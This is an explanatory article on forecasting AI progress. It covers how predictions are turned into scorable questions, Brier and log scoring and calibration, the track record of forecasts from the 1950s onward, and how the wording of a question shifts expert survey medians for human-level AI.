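# Forecasts of AI progress: methods, track record and reliability

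## What an AI forecast states and how it is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect science, work and the economy. Scientists have made such predictions since the 1950s, and researchers have collected them more systematically since about 2016. The forecasts now range from next year's score on a mathematics test to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most or all cognitive work as well as people. Policymakers consult the forecasters. How much to trust the forecasts depends on how often they turn out right, which nobody can check unless the forecasters predicted something definite.

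### From a claim to a question

The claim "AI will soon match doctors" is too vague to score directly. "Soon" has no date, "match" could mean reading X-rays as accurately as a radiologist or also being able to examine a patient, and "will" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, by Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, says researchers can score a forecast directly if it defines an event clearly enough that people can tell whether it occurred and expresses the degree of certainty as a number. In practice, a usable forecast has four parts: an event or quantity, a date, a probability (or a spread of probabilities over possible values), and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding afterwards what the answer was.

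The claim about doctors could be turned into a question that can be settled, such as "Before 1 January 2030, will a peer-reviewed trial with at least 1,000 patients report that an AI system working alone reached the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians in the trial?" A forecaster can answer 40%, and the error can be measured once the outcome is known. This question is far narrower than the claim, but it is still ambiguous because two trials might disagree. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, describes the same problem in a question about whether a journal article will find speech recognition software better than human listeners. If the article finds the software better in a few domains and worse in most, the criteria don't determine the answer. The guide also warns that an outcome can meet a question's stated criteria without being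 what the question was meant to ask about. In its example, Ford has a self-driving research division and the US government nationalizes the company, so a question about the nationalization of an "AI lab" might resolve as Yes.

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, recommend published data from an authoritative source for resolving questions, plus a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also include what they call Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, after a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does not easily pass, because people have no agreed way to tell one type of AI goal from another. The usual remedy is to replace the broad question with several narrower ones.

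The rules for scoring a forecast can matter more than the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. One LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and six were open when the panel answered. The answer counts as Yes only if the institute credibly reports a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

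Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He had looked up the Clay Institute's rules and found that it waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, so he gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. In September 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. On Mayland's reading of the rules, the 2027 question will still resolve as No and his 2% will score very well, even though the event has happened in the ordinary sense.

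Questions can also take years to resolve. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress in 2019. By June 2023, only 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Some questions had horizons of more than six years, so some of the rest were not yet due.

### Medians, ranges and disagreement

A forecast of a yes-or-no event needs only one probability. For a quantity or a date, forecasters usually give a range and a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. LEAP panelists typically enter 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A 25th percentile of 9% means the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the result will be 9% or lower.

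A median date is the date by which the estimated chance of an event reaches 50%, not a prediction that the event will happen on that date. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a median of September 2031 for the next solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036, based on 61 forecasters. The Navier–Stokes proof came before that range began, though a question that waits for the Clay Institute's verdict would not count it yet.

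A range in a forecast may describe one person's uncertainty or a group's disagreement. If one expert is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2050, their answers span twenty years even though neither expert is unsure. Two other experts who both answer 2040, and both consider anything from 2030 to 2050 plausible, agree with each other but are each unsure of the date.

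LEAP's question about work shows both kinds of variation at once. Asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the experts gave answers whose median was 18%. The middle half of their individual medians ran from 9% to 30%, which is a measure of disagreement. The typical expert's own range, taking the median of the lower and of the upper percentiles, ran from 9% to 28%, which is a measure of personal uncertainty. The two ranges are close in size here, but nothing guarantees that. Murphy and colleagues then pooled all the individual distributions into one, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and split its variance with a standard identity:

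$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid \text{expert})]}_{\text{uncertainty within experts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{expert}])}_{\text{disagreement between experts}}$$

Each expert's own uncertainty made up 53% of the total, and disagreement between experts made up 47%. A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' medians leaves out their individual uncertainty.

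### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Forecasters of AI mostly use two. The older comes from meteorology: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give both in their usual modern form. With $p$ for the probability of Yes, and $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

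$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log score} = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A perfect yes-or-no forecast scores 0 on both the Brier score and the log score. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores and more negative log scores.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass an exam by December, Ben gives 30%, and the system passes. Ana's Brier score is $(0.10-1)^2 = 0.81$ and Ben's is $(0.30-1)^2 = 0.49$. Both thought the event unlikely, but Ben's score is lower, and therefore better, because his forecast was closer to the outcome.

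| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log, if it happens | Log, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Ben, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Why square the gap or take a logarithm, when one could simply award the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* answers with a die. The honest chance of a six is about 17%, which under the simple rule earns 0.72 on average. A forecaster who claims 5% earns 0.80, so exaggeration pays. The Brier and log scores close this loophole, and statisticians call them "proper" for that reason. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

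$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The leftover term, $q(1-q)$, is the part that no skill can remove as long as the event remains a matter of chance.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if right. If wrong, the score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 0.998. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. This difference matters for dramatic AI events, to which many people assign very small probabilities. For quantities and dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, and these scores can be positive.

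Scoring conventions differ between publications. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and Ana's 0.81 becomes 1.62. Some authors flip the sign of the log score, which makes lower better.

### Calibration, luck and linked questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts say they will, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. To check this, an analyst groups forecasts by probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale.

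A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely winners from unlikely ones. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her average Brier score is better, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.

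Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single miss reveals very little about it. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Ana's forecast about the examination may have been exactly right even though she lost to Ben. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose author took part in the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, suggests that close comparisons need more. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with rivals who made random errors. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time.

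The simulation also assumed independent questions, and AI questions are rarely independent. If a new training method makes models much better at reasoning, scores in mathematics, coding and science may all jump together, and a forecaster who did not expect the method will miss on every one. Participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated several AI test results in just this way, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. A textbook formula gives a sense of the loss. If errors on $n$ questions all correlate at $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

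$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9.

Linked questions also distort rankings. Paleka and colleagues point out that when many answers depend on one event, such as an election, a contestant who treats one result as certain has a better chance of finishing first than someone who reports honest odds. The winner of an AI tournament may have made one good guess about the overall pace of progress and earned points for it on many questions. Metaculus can reduce the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, which improves the ranking but does not add evidence.

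### Baselines, benchmarks and superforecasters

A score means little without something to compare it with. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. On events that happen 5% of the time, always answering 5% earns 0.0475, with no insight into any particular case. For this reason NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples and recommends a skill score, the proportional improvement over a standard forecast:

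$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

In an example from Brier's paper, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his two-sided scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill is therefore $1 - 0.19/0.42$, or about 0.55.

That constant 30% is a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule to compare people's forecasts against. The weakest baseline is chance, which assigns 50% to a yes-or-no question or spreads probability evenly over a range of values. Historical frequency is harder to beat, where a history exists. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has used a "no change" baseline, which assumes the latest value will persist, and one that extends the current trend. A correct prediction of rapid progress shows special insight only if extending the trend would not have produced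 the same prediction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and researchers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of problems that might occupy a doctoral student in mathematics for several days. Benchmarks suit forecasters because they produce dated scores, but those scores are weaker evidence of how well a system does useful work outside the test. As scores approach the maximum, a benchmark becomes saturated and no longer measures progress. Murphy and colleagues set the saturation threshold for FrontierMath at 90%. Other forecasts concern computing power, counts of research papers, or economic indicators such as the stock market value of technology companies, all of which appeared in the tournament that Prieto analysed.

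Forecasters are often AI specialists, members of the public or superforecasters. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters' records come mainly from geopolitical questions, so their skill at forecasting AI has to be shown separately.

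### The methods in use

- In surveys, researchers put the same questions to many AI specialists and report the distribution of answers.
- In tournaments and standing panels, organizers recruit selected forecasters to answer a series of questions, often with prizes for accuracy.
- On open platforms people enter probabilities and update them as news arrives, while on prediction markets they trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities.
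- To extrapolate a trend, analysts fit a line or curve to a measured quantity and extend it into the future.
- With a model, researchers combine assumptions about inputs such as computing power and research effort, and calculate when a milestone would arrive.
- In scenarios, authors describe a possible course of events in sequence, with or without probabilities.

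## Predictions from the 1950s to the early 2010s

For the first half-century of AI research, forecasts of its progress were mostly remarks in lectures, articles and interviews. Very few included a probability, and almost nobody said how to check the outcome. Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts in 1950, when he proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must tell them apart. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) reports that he expected machines to pass about 30% of the time by 2000. That 30% is a pass rate and doesn't show how confident Turing was in his forecast.

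### The founders' deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon had written one of the first theorem-proving programs with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. He and Newell published the talk in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length.

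The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, although the win did not make it world champion. The theorem prediction also came true late, but how late depends on which theorems count as important and how much of the work the computer must do alone. The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 clearly qualifies, 59 years after the deadline. The predictions about music and psychology cannot be graded clearly, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve of the music or how to count psychological theories.

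Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. When the computer scientist Rapaport emailed him about the chess prediction, he called the full set of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was right about the direction of progress, but his predictions were about timing, and chess took forty years instead of ten.

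Simon also made a blunter and more famous forecast, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, traces it to 1960, while the online list *Timeline of AI timelines* gives its target as 1985, which implies a date of 1965. The forecast was wrong on either date. Muehlhauser, who looked up the original texts of many early forecasts, also found the surrounding passage more modest than the quotation. In it, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

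Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s and Minsky was wrong. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and "may" is compatible with any outcome. The most extravagant forecast attributed to him comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said Darrach had made the quotation up. The article also gave Turing's first name as Ronald, and a researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that Darrach described robot demonstrations he never saw.

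The mathematician I. J. Good came closest to a modern forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989, if it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined his target as a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 he had moved his prediction to 1994, plus or minus ten years. No such machine appeared in any of these periods. His 1965 forecast can't be scored exactly because "more probable than not" doesn't specify a probability. The Brier score is 0.26 if he meant 51% and 0.56 if he meant 75%.

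I. J. Good's technical guesses were more accurate than his dates. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to run many operations in parallel, which is a fair description of current systems. But he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million.

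Later forecasters relied more on arithmetic. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the brain's. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 1988 forecast of his with a target of 2010, but human-level AI did not exist by then. Armstrong and Sotala argue that steady work by many engineers makes growth in computing power fairly predictable, but that a forecast of AI also has to show that no new insight is necessary. They consider this the weak step, because insights are very hard to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote.

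The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also relied on hardware trends, predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. That date has not yet arrived, and grading the prediction will require agreement on the judges and the length of the conversation. Kurzweil also made many predictions about earlier dates, which is why Armstrong and Sotala mention him as someone whose track record people can and should assess. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies. A good record on computer hardware would support his trend lines, but it would be much weaker evidence for his views on the step from hardware to intelligence.

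### Michie's poll

These forecasters all volunteered their views. The first systematic record of their colleagues' views is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence, and how long it would be before significant industrial spin-offs appeared. Michie (1973) published the results in *Nature*, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, and warned that "an objective basis is lacking" for such predictions. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible and most of the others considered it substantial.

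According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the scientists in Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, typically 30 to 40 years. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so a scientist who thought 35 may have rounded up to 50.

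The 27% were wrong. It is harder to judge whether the 50-year answer was a little early or much too early, because the poll did not define "adult human level" and people in 2026 disagree about whether existing systems have reached it. The respondents also apparently gave no probabilities. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when hypothetical AI products would exist as prototypes and when they would be on sale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds. The next survey about human-level AI that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005.

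### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers studying the decades without surveys have to rely on predictions that individuals happened to publish. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 published predictions about AI for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the source gave a range, he took the midpoint. If it gave a year with 50% likelihood, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence by some date, he used that date unadjusted. The midpoint rule can put two predictions 50 years apart even when the people making them probably mean much the same thing. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of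 AI, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years".

Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost no feedback. The predicted dates did vary widely, often by fifty years.

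The study also tested two popular theories about these forecasts. One holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it. The other theory is that people always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them. They found some support for this theory, as 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert forecasts and from 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

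The samples are too small to establish that experts and non-experts are alike. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between 34% and 39% runs from −15 to +26 percentage points.

### A misread column

The comparison also had a more basic problem, which is that it misclassified some forecasters. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It has one for how the forecaster arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority", one of eight options. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding rests on an error. AI researchers who gave an argument for their date were counted as "non-experts", while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an "expert". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both groups.

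Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the forecasters' field. The table also includes median dates for predictions made since 2000, taken from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
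| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ considerably, although the medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference does not show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this kind of selection shifts experts' dates by decades.

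The twenty-year pattern partly remains after the correction, but it looks weaker. In the original study, 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year window, while in the recount the same share fell within a window of about fifteen years.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1990 ten people predicted AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2012 the first twenty predictions have failed and the last ten have not. The failed predictions average 15 years and the full set averages 20, even though everyone forecast in the same year and may have used the same method. Because shorter predictions come due first, the failed ones are shorter than average. If they instead resemble the whole collection, the newer forecasts in it probably differ from the older ones.

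Nor does repeating "twenty years" decade after decade prove that forecasters ignore evidence. If AI has the same chance $h$ of arriving in any given year, the median wait is always about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{h},$$

which is 20 years when $h$ is 3.5%, in 1960 as in 2010. Still, fifty years without human-level AI should have made a forecaster doubt that $h$ was so high.

### How general the early optimism was

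AI Impacts cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey results that had been recorded as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added missing ones, leaving 65 predictions in total. Six date from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that by chance is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, so the early public forecasts seem to have been unusually optimistic.

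The original collection of predictions accidentally included Michie's poll twice. People who volunteer a date in public tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. When AI Impacts compared similar groups, the difference was about a decade.

Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers exaggerate it. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive, and some prominent scientists were cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated neural networks within a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Forecasts of human-level AI nearly stopped after about 1973, and the collection has only three individual ones from 1971 to 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that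 reproduced specialists' decisions in a narrow field.

Michie's poll doesn't show how hopeful researchers were in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It came after fifteen years of slow progress, and some respondents may have been much more hopeful in 1960.

### Using the old record to judge new forecasts

The collection is a poor sample of what experts believed. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a much larger count of about 1,300 predictions by 2018.

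A larger collection would not fix everything, because all the forecasts concern the same event. Their errors are so closely linked that 95 of them provide little more evidence than one. Also, until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late. For example, a 1970 forecast that it would take 300 years has not yet been proved wrong. This asymmetry is part of the reason AI forecasters appear to have always been too optimistic.

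Forecasts without probabilities also can't be checked for calibration. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts in general were too imprecise to judge. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that AGI forecasting still lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Modern surveys of researchers do at least ask a defined group for probabilities.

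The old predictions therefore cannot give an error rate for today's forecasts, or a number of years to add to them. But they show that eminence and confidence are weak reasons to believe a date, since Simon, Minsky and Good were eminent and confident but wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to attach much more uncertainty to any date for human-level AI still holds despite the spreadsheet error, because the fifty-year gaps between forecasts do not depend on how one labels the forecasters.

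## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The scientists in Michie's 1972 poll had to decide for themselves what "adult human intelligence" in a machine would mean. Later researchers wrote definitions but did not agree on one. Differences in wording have moved the median date by decades, so a date means little unless the reader also knows how the question was worded.

### Turning "human-level AI" into a question

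Anyone who writes a question about human-level AI has to make several choices. The human could be an average worker, a very good one or the best in the world. The work could be everything people do or only non-physical tasks. Machines might have to do all of it or most of it, and they might or might not have to be cheaper than people. The date could be when a laboratory can build the system, when a customer can buy it, or when it has changed the economy.

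The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 article on surveys from 2022 and 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. They also asked about full automation of labor, the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

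*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that used the same abbreviation, HLMI, for a less demanding milestone, human-level machine intelligence. This milestone is reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

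Metaculus has two AGI questions, both defined by specific tests. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a system to pass a fairly lenient Turing test and a test of working out what pronouns refer to, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

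The harder question drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a prediction market on the same question, reproduces the criteria. A single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
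- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic and professional fields, with at least 75% in every field;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus text that lacks the 75% minimum. Metaculus may have edited the question after Manifold copied it. If so, the forecast of anyone who answered the stricter version and never returned now applies to a slightly different event.

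| Definition | Amount of work | Physical work | Human standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 and 2023 surveys | Every task | Included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| HLMI, 2019 survey | Over 90% of relevant tasks | Included | Median paid worker, 2019 | None stated |
| AGI, LEAP | 90% of tasks in each occupation | Excluded | 90th percentile, 2025 | Five times human labor |
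| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Four tests | None | Differs by test | None stated |
| General AI, Metaculus | Four tests | One model car | Differs by test | None stated |

Suppose a company sells a system that does the work of excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers for three times their wages but cannot control a robot arm. If it performs equally well in other office jobs, it is AGI under LEAP's definition. It is not HLMI in the 2023 sense because it costs too much and cannot wire a house, and it fails the Metaculus question because it cannot assemble the model car. A different system might pass all four Metaculus tests but be unable to run a month-long project, which LEAP's definition would probably require.

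Summaries often blur these differences. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to satisfy than "every task better and more cheaply". A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own article gives LEAP's standard as "top human performance", although the question used the 90th percentile.

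### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116. This 69-year gap is the largest wording effect in the surveys, and it is in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so for any year $t$

$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \;\ge\; P(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

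Full automation should therefore have the earlier median, or the same one. It had a much later one in all three surveys.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original analysis of the 2016 survey, put full automation 122 years away. That is within two years of the date in the table, so the 2016 result was not an error in one calculation. The gap between HLMI and full automation is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. The 2023 forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

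Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the choice between "task" and "occupation" was not the only difference between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who fears a major war could therefore give a later date for full automation without contradiction. This may explain part of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought disruption very likely.

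The order of the questions may matter more. Before the 774 people in the full-automation group gave a date, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the occupation hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads the words "every task" and thinks of typical tasks.

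In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The answers about which occupation would be automated last give this little support. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

Respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake when they wrote that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But language models drafted most of their text, so this is weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question.

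The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this calculation assumes no acceleration, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach that level.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and suggests reporting that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the two wordings, but it merges two sets of answers that cannot both be right if the questions describe the same event.

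### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys also varied the form of the answer. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents who were asked about HLMI gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form).

A person with consistent beliefs who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" in one form and "50%" in the other. But counting from 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for people who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned the forms at random to large groups, so a difference this big is very unlikely to reflect different beliefs.

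The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts. The effect may arise because asking for the year of 90% probability implies that such a year exists, while asking for probabilities lets a skeptic answer 5%. The years named in the question might also influence what respondents consider a reasonable time scale.

Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight. They fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and average the curves:

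$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the event happening within $t$ years. The published median is the year in which the average curve $\bar F$ reaches 50%.

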